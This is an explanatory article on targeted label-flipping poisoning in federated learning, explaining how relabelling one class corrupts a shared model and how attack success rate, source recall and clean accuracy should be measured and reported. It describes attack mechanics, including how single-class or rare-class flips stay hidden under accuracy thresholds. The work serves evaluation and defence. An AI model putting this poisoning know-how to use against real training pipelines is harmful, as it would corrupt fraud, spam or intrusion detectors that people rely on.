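# Targeted label-flipping in federated learning: measuring attack success and clean accuracy separately

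## How flipping the labels of one class poisons a shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not share. A phone maker can use it to improve a photo classifier with its customers' pictures without collecting them from the phones. Label flipping is a simple attack on this kind of training. A participant changes the labels on its own training examples, for instance by marking every airplane as a bird, and the shared model learns the mistake. An attack on a single class is hard to measure because the model can stop recognizing that class and keep most of its overall accuracy, and a defence can prevent the intended mistake while making the model worse in some other way.

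### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google. In their terms the participating devices are clients, and a central server coordinates them. Training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, its parameters.
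2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own examples, typically for one or a few passes.
3. Each client sends the changed parameters (its update) back to the server.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The formula for step 4 is the aggregation rule. The standard one, FedAvg, is an average that weights each client by the amount of data it trained on:

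w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters that client k returns, nₖ is its number of training examples, and N is the total number of examples held by the clients in that round. McMahan and colleagues divided nₖ by the total over all clients. The version here, which counts only the chosen clients, comes from *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023). If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If all clients hold the same number of examples, the result is a plain mean.

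Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often does not produce a usable network. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random parameters, the result performed badly. When the two classifiers started from the same parameters and trained on different small samples, the average was better than either one. FedAvg meets this condition because every client begins the round from the same model. However, it weights each client's model only by how much data the client has, regardless of the quality of that data.

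### Why the server cannot check the labels

The server receives model parameters but no training examples, so it cannot check images against their labels. Federated learning is designed this way, which means flipped labels can go unnoticed. Some deployments also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that this prevents the server from examining any single client's contribution.

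Updates leak some information about labels. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) had a client take one training step on five private sketches, then tried to infer the labels from its update. They recovered all five, but only with a tuning weight inside a narrow range; a simpler rule recovered four. With only the average update from five or ten clients, they accounted for 75% of the labels, less than the 80% they would have got by assuming that all classes were equally common.

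However, even perfect recovery would not expose a flip, because it would give the server the labels the client trained on, including the false ones. The server would also need the images to know that those labels are false.

### The targeted flip

The usual definition of targeted label-flipping comes from Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. The attacker chooses a source class and a target class, and every malicious client relabels all its source-class examples as the target class. In their example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, airplane photographs are labelled as birds but are otherwise unchanged. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) mention two cases outside image recognition, where the attack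 could relabel spam as non-spam or fraudulent transactions as legitimate.

After the relabelling, a malicious client follows the protocol exactly. It uses the same model, loss function, optimiser and settings as an honest client, and sends back the resulting update. The threat model of Tolpegin and colleagues gives the attacker few other powers. They assume that it controls some percentage of the clients, having added its own devices, broken into other people's or bribed their owners. It cannot see or alter anyone else's data, and the server is honest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider a stronger attacker that can rewrite the local training procedure and scale up an update before sending it, and Xie and colleagues describe clients that exaggerate nₖ to gain weight in the average. A label flipper does neither and needs no knowledge of the model, so a non-expert can carry out the attack.

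Jebreel and colleagues use the last layer of the network to explain how flipped labels in one client's data affect the shared model. This layer has one output per class and converts those outputs into probabilities. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the error at each output is the predicted probability minus the label's value, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Training moves each output in the direction opposite to its error.

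Suppose the current model gives an airplane photograph a probability of 0.7 for airplane and 0.2 for bird. The error for each class is the predicted probability minus the label value. An honest client labels the photograph airplane, so the errors are 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 for airplane and 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 for bird, and training raises the airplane output and lowers the bird output. A malicious client labels the same photograph bird, so the errors are 0.7 − 0 = +0.7 for airplane and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for bird, and training lowers the airplane output and raises the bird output. These errors are larger because the false label is further from the current prediction, so they change the outputs more strongly.

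FedAvg weights these opposing updates by the number of examples each client trained on. If this were equivalent to a single training run on the pooled data, and a share q of all airplane examples were labeled bird, the updates would cancel when the model gave airplanes a probability q of being birds. Real training only approximates this, because clients take many steps between averages and a round may include several attackers or none. The damage is concentrated on airplanes because the malicious client has correct labels for ships, cats and trucks, so on those classes its updates push the model in the same direction as everyone else's.

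That concentration helps the attacker. *GShield* (2025), a proposed defence, defines the attack in a way that requires overall performance not to suffer significantly. Tolpegin and colleagues note that leaving the other classes alone makes detection less likely.

### All-class flips and backdoors

The name "label flipping" also covers attacks that change every label. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) tests a defence against such an attack. The defence scores each update against the other updates of the same round, gives more weight to clients with a good record and rejects extreme updates. The test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 50 clients, ten of them malicious. Each malicious client replaced every label y with (y + 1) mod 10, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0.

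This attack has no source class. It corrupts all ten digits at once, so its aim is presumably to lower overall accuracy. Shrestha and Joshi accordingly report accuracy during and at the end of training, along with the shares of malicious and honest updates that their defence accepted. These measures suit an all-class flip, but they do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who only wants airplanes classified as birds. The paper's full title refers to "Label-Flipping Attacks" without specifying which kind.

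Other recent papers also differ in what they mean by label flipping. *SecureAFL* (2026) replaces label y with z − 1 − y, where z is the number of classes, so with ten classes it swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) classifies its "LabelFlip" as a Byzantine attack, along with attacks that add noise to updates or reverse their signs. Galil et al. (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, call label flipping a targeted attack and allow it to affect one class or several. It is safer to identify an attack by the rule that maps old labels to new ones than by its name.

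Unlike a label flip, a backdoor causes the attacker's intended mistake only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran both attacks on the same sketch classifier. For the label flip, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts without changing the drawings. For the backdoor, they took a fifth of their training sketches, taken from every class except donut, painted a small white pattern into the corner of each and relabelled them as donuts. The flip succeeds if the model classifies ordinary circles as donuts, while the backdoor succeeds if it classifies a sketch of anything as a donut once the pattern is added.

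Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe semantic backdoors, whose trigger occurs naturally in the scene, so the attacker doesn't have to add it. For example, the model might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird but still label all other cars correctly. This resembles a targeted flip, and arguably the only difference is that a flip affects the whole source class. The difference matters a good deal for testing, because ordinary test images of the source class are enough to reveal a flip but may include hardly any cars with racing stripes.

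### Reading the mistakes from a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table showing how often a model predicted each class for examples of each true class. The one below uses invented numbers for a three-class model tested on 100 images per class after an airplane-to-bird attack.

| True class | Predicted airplane | Predicted bird | Predicted ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 40 | 52 | 8 |
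| Bird | 3 | 93 | 4 |
| Ship | 4 | 2 | 94 |

Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The errors the attacker wanted are in the airplane row, where the model classified 52 airplanes as birds. The model also classified 8 airplanes as ships and 3 birds as airplanes, but the attacker was not aiming for those errors, because the attack relabeled airplanes as birds. Some authors put the true classes in the columns, so it helps to check the headings before reading a cell.

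The three attacks affect the confusion matrix differently. An all-class flip such as y + 1 moves counts in every row from the diagonal to the next class. A backdoor may leave the matrix looking normal, so a tester has to build a second one from test images that contain the trigger.

The count to use from the airplane row depends on the attacker's goal, which the papers define differently. For Tolpegin and colleagues, the goal is to have airplanes classified as birds, so 52 is the relevant count. Jebreel and colleagues write that the attackers want to degrade performance on the source class as much as possible, and by that standard all 60 lost airplanes count. The two definitions give similar results when nearly all the errors go to the target class, but the results differ when a defence, or the attack itself, scatters airplanes over other classes.

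### How the data are spread over the clients

The effect of a flip also depends on how the airplane images are distributed among clients. Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples are a random draw from one common pool, so that all clients have roughly the same mix of classes. In practice, client data are usually non-IID, because people photograph different things. McMahan and colleagues built an IID and a non-IID version of MNIST. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, which left most clients with only two digits.

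Many experiments now draw class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how uneven they are. In the survey by Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, α values of 0.1 and below count as extremely non-IID, about 0.3 to 1 as moderate, and 100 and above as practically IID. Shrestha and Joshi used 0.5 and 0.1.

How the data is split among clients affects the attack, because a client can flip only the labels of examples it holds. In the sorted MNIST version, each digit fills about 20 of the 200 blocks, so roughly four in five clients hold no examples of a given digit. An attacker who captured one of those clients could not flip that digit's labels.

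Non-IID data can also make poisoned updates harder to detect. When clients hold IID data, honest updates resemble one another, so a poisoned one may stand out. Honest updates vary more when the data is non-IID, and Shrestha and Joshi warn that a statistically unusual update need not be malicious. In the extreme case that Jebreel and colleagues consider, each client holds a single class. An attacker who has only airplane images and relabels them "bird" then trains on a data set labelled entirely "bird", as does an honest client who has only bird images. A defence that rejects such updates may reject honest ones as well as poisoned ones.

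A test should therefore check both whether the model classifies airplanes as birds, as the attacker intended, and whether it still classifies airplanes and everything else correctly.

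## Choosing and defining the numbers to measure

Testing a targeted flip takes five numbers. Four come from the confusion matrix of the attacked model, and the fifth comes from a control run that repeats the same training without an attacker. In the formulas below, n(i, j) is the number of test examples of true class i that the model labels as class j. The source class is s, the target class is t, n(s) is the number of test examples in the source class, and N is the total number of test examples. The last column uses the invented airplane-to-bird matrix from the previous section.

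| Number | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of all unaltered test examples that the model labels correctly | Σᵢ n(i, i) / N | (40 + 93 + 94) / 300 = 75.7% |
| Source recall | Share of source-class examples that it labels correctly | n(s, s) / n(s) | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of source-class examples that it labels as the target class | n(s, t) / n(s) | 52 / 100 = 52% |
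| Third-class errors | Share of source-class examples that it labels as neither | Σⱼ n(s, j) / n(s), for j other than s and t | 8 / 100 = 8% |
| Background rate | The ASR of the control run | n(s, t) / n(s), from the control matrix | 4%, if that model labels 4 airplanes as birds |

### Where the lost source examples go

The model gives each source-class example exactly one label, so three of these numbers must add up:

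source recall + ASR + third-class errors = 1

A high source recall therefore guarantees a low ASR. If the model correctly labels 95% of airplanes, it can label at most 5% of them as birds. But source recall can also be low when ASR is low. Suppose a defence cuts the number of airplanes labelled as birds from 52 to 2 out of 100, but the model still labels only 40 correctly and now labels the other 58 as ships. ASR has dropped to 2%, but source recall is still 40%.

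In the opening experiment of *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), ten honest clients each held the images of one MNIST digit, and the malicious clients held 1s labelled as 7s. The model's errors on 1s were concentrated in the target class, 7. The paper reports the recall of 1s and the ASR. The last column subtracts both from 100% to give the share of 1s classified as neither 1 nor 7.

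| Malicious clients | 1s labelled as 1 | 1s labelled as 7 | 1s labelled as another digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |

The number of 1s misclassified as digits other than 7 hardly changed, so almost every 1 that the model stopped recognizing was misclassified as a 7. Either of the two reported numbers would have been enough to describe this attack.

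Once a defence is in place, it is not safe to assume that misclassified source-class examples go to the target class. Jebreel and colleagues tested a rule that sets each model parameter to the median of the clients' values. When each client held examples of only one digit, the rule reached an ASR of 0% in most cases but did poorly on overall accuracy or source recall. Where source recall was low and ASR was 0%, the misclassified source digits must have gone to classes other than the target.

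How much third-class errors matter depends on the task. Fung and colleagues also attacked a network-traffic classifier with 23 classes, most of them kinds of intrusion, by relabelling intrusions as "Normal". Mistaking one kind of intrusion for another is a third-class error but presumably still raises an alarm, whereas an intrusion classified as "Normal" goes unnoticed.

### Subtracting the errors the model makes anyway

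Models confuse some similar classes even without an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues counted these confusions in models trained on clean data and called the result the baseline misclassification count. On CIFAR-10, whose test set has 1,000 images per class, the model labelled 16 airplanes as birds (1.6%), 56 automobiles as trucks (5.6%) and 200 dogs as cats (20%). Given these background rates, an ASR of 20% would be a serious result for an airplane-to-bird attack but would show no effect from a dog-to-cat attack.

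Background rates can also be very small. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured 0.60% for circles labelled as donuts, which is 3 of 500 test images. With one malicious client out of ten, the ASR was again 0.60%, so the attack had no measurable effect. Under a defence they tested, a stronger attack ended at 0.80%, which is a third more than the background rate but only one additional image.

Since the three shares add to 1 in both runs, comparing the runs splits the loss of source recall into two parts:

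loss of source recall = (ASR − background rate) + increase in third-class errors

The first part is the mistake the attacker wanted. The second is other damage, which may come from the attack or the defence. Reporting ASR and the background rate separately is better than reporting only their difference, because a reader needs the full ASR to calculate the third-class errors.

The formula can also be used to estimate ASR from a paper that reports only recall. Tolpegin and colleagues give the loss of source recall for each attack but no ASR. For dog-to-cat, their figures imply a recall of 69.2% without an attack. With a background rate of 20%, that leaves about 11% for third-class errors. When the attacker controlled 30% of the clients, recall fell to 19.7%. If third-class errors stayed at about 11%, the ASR was near 70%. Without that assumption, the recall figure is consistent with any ASR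 from 0% to 80.3%. The loss of recall therefore cannot establish their conclusion that the attack makes the model label source-class images as the target class, although the conclusion is very likely true.

### Tasks with only two classes

With only two classes, every misclassified source example is assigned to the target class, so the identity reduces to ASR = 1 − source recall and reporting both is redundant. Spam filtering and fraud detection usually have two classes, as does simple intrusion detection, where a model labels network traffic as either attack or benign. One of Jebreel and colleagues' tasks is also binary, with malicious clients relabelling positive film reviews as negative.

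In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, partly built from a simulated quantum circuit, to recognize denial-of-service traffic. They trained it centrally rather than with federated learning, but the measurement is the same. They relabelled 5%, 10% or 15% of the attack examples as benign and defined ASR as the share of all true attack examples in the test set that the model then classified as benign, which is known in intrusion detection as the miss rate.

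At 5% and 10% the ASR was zero. At 15%, which meant 170 false labels among 1,134, it jumped to 38.7%. The test set held 284 attack and 216 benign examples, so the published percentages are enough to rebuild the confusion matrix for the 15% case:

| True class | Predicted attack | Predicted benign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 174 | 110 |
| Benign | 6 | 210 |

The false positive rate, the share of benign examples that the model classifies as attacks, is useful alongside ASR here. It fell from 11.1% to 5.1% and then 2.8% as the share of false labels grew. Ajmal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was shifting towards predicting "benign", which reduces false alarms but lets real attacks through. Source recall would not have shown the improvement on benign traffic because it is calculated only from attack examples.

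Rebuilding the matrix also tests whether the published numbers describe the same model. For the 15% case, the matrix gives an accuracy of 384/500, or 76.8%, close to the reported 76.4%. For the 10% case, no missed attacks and a false positive rate of 5.1% imply an accuracy of 97.8%, but the reported accuracy in the same row is 90.2%. The accuracy is an average over five training runs with different random starting points, while the ASR and false positive rate apparently come from one selected model. Formulas connecting these numbers only work when they all come from the same model.

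A flip in a two-class task need not be targeted. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), one of three clients randomly reversed up to 60% of its labels, marking attack traffic as benign and benign traffic as attacks. Like an all-class flip, this flip has no source class. *BRFID* reports no attack success rate (ASR), only the shared model's accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), both of which stayed above 0.999.

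### When the attack changes the input

Research on backdoors also uses the term attack success rate (ASR), but for a different measurement. In their sketch experiments, Perifanis and Pavlidis computed the label-flipping attack's ASR on 500 unaltered circle images. For the backdoor attack, they added the trigger to each of the 4,500 test images that were not donuts and computed the ASR on those.

The 500 circles are also among the 5,000 images used to measure clean accuracy, so every circle on which the flip succeeds also counts as an error in clean accuracy. The triggered images are not in that set, so a backdoor can succeed on all of them without lowering clean accuracy. Accordingly, when all ten clients were malicious, the flip reached an ASR of 97.8% and clean accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points from the control run, while the backdoor reached 54.7% and clean accuracy fell by only 0.8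 points.

A label flip's attack success rate (ASR) and the model's clean accuracy are related, but neither can replace the other. A model with 90% clean accuracy could be misclassifying every example of one of ten classes, or making a few more mistakes in every class.

The three-part identity has a counterpart for backdoors. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, defines robust accuracy as the share of triggered examples that the model still labels with their original class. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 1, and the gap is the share of triggered examples that a defence has kept out of the target class without restoring the correct label. Across four image datasets, the gap was smallest for CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, and grew with the number of classes up to Tiny ImageNet, with 200. It seems plausible that third-class errors behave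 similarly after a label flip, since more classes mean more possible wrong answers, but the comparison covered only backdoors.

Some definitions also exclude some examples. *DHBE* (2023), a method for removing backdoors, measures ASR only on inputs that the model labels correctly before the trigger is added, to avoid crediting the attack with mistakes the model makes anyway. For a label flip, this rule would always give zero because there is no trigger, so each image has only one version, and a model that labels it correctly cannot also label it as the target class. An adapted measure would have to select the source-class examples that the control model labels correctly and count how many the attacked model labels as the target.

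The choice of denominator can change a result a lot. Ajmal and colleagues also ran an attack that leaves training alone and slightly alters the inputs at test time. They measured its success only on examples that the model had classified correctly before the alteration. One of their models missed 15 of 60 attack examples before any alteration. The smallest alteration then succeeded on 22 of the other 45, or 48.9%. If the model still missed the original 15, it now missed 37 of 60, or 62%. Both percentages are correct, but only the second is comparable with the ASR they report for label flipping.

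### How published definitions differ

The definition of ASR used here goes back at least to Fung and colleagues, who defined it for their digits as the share of 1s in the test set that the final model classifies as 7s. Later in the paper they call a similar measure the attack rate and also apply it to backdoors, with the altered images in place of the source class. Jebreel and colleagues report overall accuracy, source class accuracy and source-to-target ASR, as does Lu (2026) in *SRFed*, a defence for encrypted updates. Lu observes that ASR tends to rise as source accuracy falls. Because source accuracy, ASR and the rate of third-class errors sum to 1, this must happen as long as third-class errors stay roughly constant, so it is not separate evidence that a defence works.

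Other names are less clear. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), a defence for intrusion detection, uses "Attack Class Accuracy" for performance on "the targeted labels" and "Benign Class Accuracy" for the classes that are neither source nor target. If "targeted labels" means the source class, Attack Class Accuracy is source recall. If it means the target class, the measure may improve under attack. Tolpegin and colleagues found that target-class recall on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points while source-class recall fell by about 6 points, presumably because a model that predicts the target class more often also recognizes more of its real examples.

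A number labeled ASR may not measure anything separate from accuracy. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-class model of network traffic trained with two clients, one of which had reversed some of its labels. It reports an accuracy of 0.0428 and an ASR of 0.9564 with 1% of the labels reversed, and an accuracy of 0.9680 and an ASR of 0.0329 with 3% reversed. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 1, so the reported ASR is nearly identical to the model's overall error rate.

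To compute ASR, the researchers "flipped the labels of the complete test data and noted the accuracy". In a two-class task, a prediction matches the flipped label exactly when it is wrong about the true one, so this ASR is the overall error rate, or 1 minus accuracy. It counts both malicious traffic that the model calls benign and benign traffic that it calls malicious, and it adds no information to the accuracy reported beside it. This differs from the two-class identity, which relates ASR to source recall rather than overall accuracy. The reported ASR and accuracy sum to within a few thousandths of 1, and the small differences suggest that the two numbers came from slightly different test runs.

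Nowroozi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if accuracy and ASR were both at least 0.40, reasoning that a good attack leaves accuracy high enough to escape notice. When ASR is 1 minus accuracy, only a model with an accuracy between 0.40 and 0.60 can pass, which is roughly what guessing would achieve on balanced data. None of their 20 label-flipping runs fell in that range, and they concluded that label flipping is ineffective. An attack that did what its author wanted would also have failed this test.

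The model trained without an attack had an accuracy of 0.9680, the same as with 3% of the labels reversed. With 10% reversed, the accuracy was 0.0320, exactly 1 minus that value. These numbers could come from models that each gave every example the same label, if 96.8% of the test examples belonged to one class. Overall accuracy cannot show whether this happened, but the recall of each class would, because it would be 1 for the class the model always predicted and 0 for the other.

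The paper also tests an attack that changes the values of an input feature instead of the labels, and measures its ASR on altered test data. In this case, accuracy and ASR do not add up to 1. With 1% of the values changed, accuracy was 0.9642 and ASR was 0.9628. The paper thus uses "ASR" for two different calculations, so comparing its label-flipping ASR with its feature-poisoning ASR is not meaningful.

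### Two meanings of "clean accuracy"

"Clean" can describe the test examples or the model. As defined above, clean accuracy is the attacked model's accuracy on unaltered examples. Elsewhere, the term can mean the accuracy of a model that was never attacked, which under our definition is the clean accuracy of the control run.

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) use the word in the second way in *PVBRF-ID*. One goal for their federated intrusion detector is "clean accuracy" close to FedAvg's, and they check this in runs without attackers. The two methods scored almost the same in those runs, 0.708 and 0.706 in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes. But FedAvg's clean score did not indicate how it would perform under attack. When malicious clients reversed the signs of their updates, FedAvg dropped to 0.091, while the new method stayed at 0.696.

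A single paper can use "clean accuracy" in both senses. *BackdoorBench* defines it as accuracy on clean samples, which also covers attacked models, but then uses the term as the heading for the accuracy of normally trained models. Ajmal and colleagues use "Clean Acc." as a column heading for poisoned models and "clean model accuracy" for the unpoisoned model.

Label flipping doesn't change the test images, so for each number we need to know which model was tested. Judging a defence requires the accuracy of both the attacked model and a control model trained without an attack, using the same aggregation rule for both. The control run shows whether the defence lowers accuracy even when there is no attack.

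## Calculating how much accuracy a successful attack can cost

Clean accuracy is the average of every class's recall, weighted by each class's share of the test set. An attack that harms only one class can therefore lower accuracy by at most that class's share. This lets a tester calculate, before running any experiments, how much damage to the class would be consistent with a given accuracy.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum of recalls

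Let n(i) be the number of test examples in class i and R(i) = n(i, i) / n(i) the recall of that class. Its prevalence, π(i) = n(i) / N, is its share of the test set. The model gets n(i) · R(i) examples of class i right, so adding up the classes and dividing by N gives

clean accuracy = Σᵢ n(i, i) / N = Σᵢ π(i) · R(i)

The prevalences belong to the test set and stay the same whichever model the tester evaluates. The difference between the attacked model and the control model is therefore

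change in accuracy = Σᵢ π(i) · (change in R(i))

If the attack changes only the recall of the source class s, a single term remains, and an accuracy loss of d corresponds to a source recall loss of d / π(s). Real results can come close to this. When all clients in the sketch experiment of Perifanis and Pavlidis were malicious, the model lost 97.8% of a class with a prevalence of 10%. The expected accuracy drop was 9.78 points, and the measured drop was 9.70.

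### What one point of accuracy can hide

Suppose a tester accepts a defence if clean accuracy falls by no more than 1 percentage point. The table shows what this threshold allows when all classes are equally common and the attack affects only the source class. The last column assumes that the control model correctly classifies 80% of source-class examples and the attacked model none of them.

| Number of classes | Prevalence of the source class | Source recall loss that costs 1 point of accuracy | Accuracy cost of losing the whole class |
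|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 points | 40 points |
| 10 | 10% | 10 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 1% | 100 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | more than the class has | 0.08 points |

The limit of 1 point allows the model to miss an additional tenth of all airplanes if there are ten classes, and every image in the class if there are a hundred. Tolpegin and colleagues warned, without this calculation, that targeted flips become much stealthier on datasets with a hundred or more classes.

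The source class can also make up a small share of the test set because examples of it are rare. If a test set of 10,000 images has ten classes but only 50 images of the source class, misclassifying all 50 lowers accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points. Rare classes are often the ones that matter, such as fraudulent payments or a serious disease.

Because of these weights, accuracy also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives a two-class example in which recall is 60% for one class and 66.7% for the other. Doubling the number of examples in the second class raises accuracy from 62.5% to 63.6%, although the model is no better at recognizing either class. Macro recall, the unweighted average of the class recalls, stays at 63.3%. Opitz shows that macro recall equals the accuracy on a test set reweighted to make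 all classes equally common.

Macro recall is more sensitive than overall accuracy to an attack on a rare class. In the example with 50 source images out of 10,000, misclassifying all the source images would lower macro recall by up to 10 points, but overall accuracy by up to 0.5. Macro recall does not help when there are many classes, because with a hundred classes, each contributes only a hundredth of the average. Source recall and ASR avoid both problems because they are calculated only over source-class examples.

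### When other classes improve

The calculation so far assumes that the other classes stay as they were. In general, the loss of source recall is

loss of source recall = (d + G) / π(s)

where G is the sum of π(i) · (change in R(i)) over all classes except the source. If the other classes improve on balance, G is positive and the source class has lost more than d / π(s). If they get worse, it has lost less. So d / π(s) is an estimate that can be wrong in either direction. The only firm upper limit on the loss is the source recall of the control model.

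A targeted flip tends to make G positive, because it often raises the recall of the target class. If the target class is much more common than the source class, a small gain in its recall can outweigh a complete loss of recall in the source class.

In fraud detection, a successful attack can even raise accuracy. Suppose 1% of the test payments are fraudulent, and the control model recognizes 80% of the fraudulent payments and 97% of the legitimate ones. Its accuracy is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 97% = 96.8%. An attacker relabels fraud as legitimate, and the resulting model misses all fraud but recognizes 99.5% of legitimate payments. The attack has succeeded completely, yet the model's accuracy is 98.5%, which is 1.7 points higher than the control's.

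### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues measured both accuracy and source recall on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes with 1,000 test images each, so every class has a prevalence of 10%.

Tolpegin and colleagues divided the training images at random among 50 clients, giving each client 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or 1,200 from Fashion-MNIST. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked 5 clients, each client trained for one pass over its data, and the server took the plain mean of the resulting models. The malicious fraction ranged from 2% to 50%, with 10% as the default. They chose the malicious clients at random, repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

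For each dataset, the experiments used one pair of classes that the unattacked model often confused, one that it rarely confused and one in between. The CIFAR-10 pairs were dog to cat, airplane to bird and automobile to truck. The Fashion-MNIST pairs were shirt to T-shirt, trouser to dress and coat to shirt.

The next table gives their results for dogs relabelled as cats. The last column is the loss of dog recall multiplied by dogs' 10% prevalence, which is the expected accuracy loss if recall for the other classes had not changed.

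| Malicious fraction | Measured loss of dog recall | Expected accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 4% | 3.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 7.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 25.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 49.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 40% | 69.2 points | 6.9 points |

With 10% malicious clients, the model misclassified about 80 more of the 1,000 dogs, and a tester who tolerates a 1-point loss of accuracy would still have accepted the model. With 40%, dog recall fell to about zero, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, a drop of 3.9 points instead of the expected 6.9.

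Accuracy over ten equally sized classes fell by 3.9 points, so the ten recalls together fell by 39 points. Dog recall alone fell by 69.2 points, so the other nine recalls must have risen by about 30 points in total, presumably mostly for cats. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures and assumed that only dog recall had changed would have estimated its loss at 39 points, little more than half the true loss.

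Tolpegin and colleagues also give the recall changes separately for the source class, the target class and all remaining classes together, apparently at the default of 10% malicious clients. For dog to cat, the changes are −6.12, +3.00 and +0.17 points. Their text describes all three as losses, but the source figures are negative and the target figures positive, so a positive number has to be a gain. The sum is

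−6.12 + 3.00 + 0.17 = −2.95

Dividing by the ten classes gives an accuracy change of about −0.3 points. If the 0.17 were a loss, the result would be −0.33, so the uncertain sign hardly matters. The improvement in cats offset about half of the damage to dogs. The same calculation for the other five pairs gives accuracy losses between 0.2 points for trouser to dress and 0.75 points for coat to shirt.

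With 10% malicious clients, the loss is 6.12 points in this breakdown but 7.9 points in the table above. The gap is larger for airplane to bird, at 6.28 and 10.2 points. The breakdown and the table probably come from separate sets of runs, so the exact sizes deserve less weight than the pattern.

The damage sometimes jumped as the share of malicious clients grew. Trouser recall fell by only 2.4 points with 20% malicious clients, but by 40.3 points with 30%. The most easily confused pair of classes also wasn't always the most vulnerable. With 40% malicious clients, airplane recall fell by 73 points, more than dog recall, although the unattacked model confused dogs with cats far more often than airplanes with birds.

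Tolpegin and colleagues plotted accuracy against source recall with the two scales in a ratio of 1 to 10, and concluded that accuracy closely follows source recall. The two do fall together, but the 1-to-10 ratio holds only if recall on the other classes stays the same, and in their strongest dog-to-cat attacks it improved a great deal.

### A related result for image generators

*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies the same kind of flip in models that generate images. A conditional GAN trains a generator, which produces images of a requested class, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real images. In one experiment, malicious clients relabelled handwritten 3s as 2s so that a user who asked for a 2 would sometimes get a 3.

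Their measure of poisoning strength, β, is the share of the material for the target class t that really comes from the source class:

β = Δ / (π(t) + Δ), where Δ = α · p · r · π(s)

Here α is the malicious fraction, p is the share of source-class images that each malicious client relabels, and r is the extra weight it gives them in training. Suppose the two classes are equally common, 5 of 50 clients are malicious, and those 5 relabel all their source-class images. With no extra weight, β is 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.09. With r = 5, it is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33.

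If the generator learns exactly what the labels tell it, its images for the target class follow the mixture

(1 − β) · P(t) + β · P(s)

where P(t) and P(s) are the distributions of real target and source images. Shah and Ghosh compared this mixture with each of the two real distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For small β they proved two results, in which χ² is a constant that measures how different the two classes are:

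- The divergence of the source class from the mixture falls by about β · χ². This is the semantic damage, since it means that the images drawn for "2" are becoming more like 3s.
- The divergence of the real target class from the mixture rises by only about (β² / 2) · χ². The term proportional to β vanishes because the mixture has to add exactly as much probability in some places as it removes in others.

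At β = 0.1, the two factors are 0.1 and 0.005. Doubling β doubles the damage and quadruples the deviation, but the deviation is still much smaller.

The quadratic result applies to a measure computed on the target class alone. A measure computed without labels averages over all classes, which dilutes the signal again. Shah and Ghosh tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones (lower is better). They trained with 50 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. The next table shows their FID scores with r = 5.

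| Dataset | Measure | No attack | 5 of 50 clients malicious | All clients malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | FID over all classes | 28.4 | 28.6 | 30.1 |
| FEMNIST | FID of the target class | 31.7 | 47.2 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | FID over all classes | 52.6 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FID of the target class | 58.4 | 84.1 | 149.2 |

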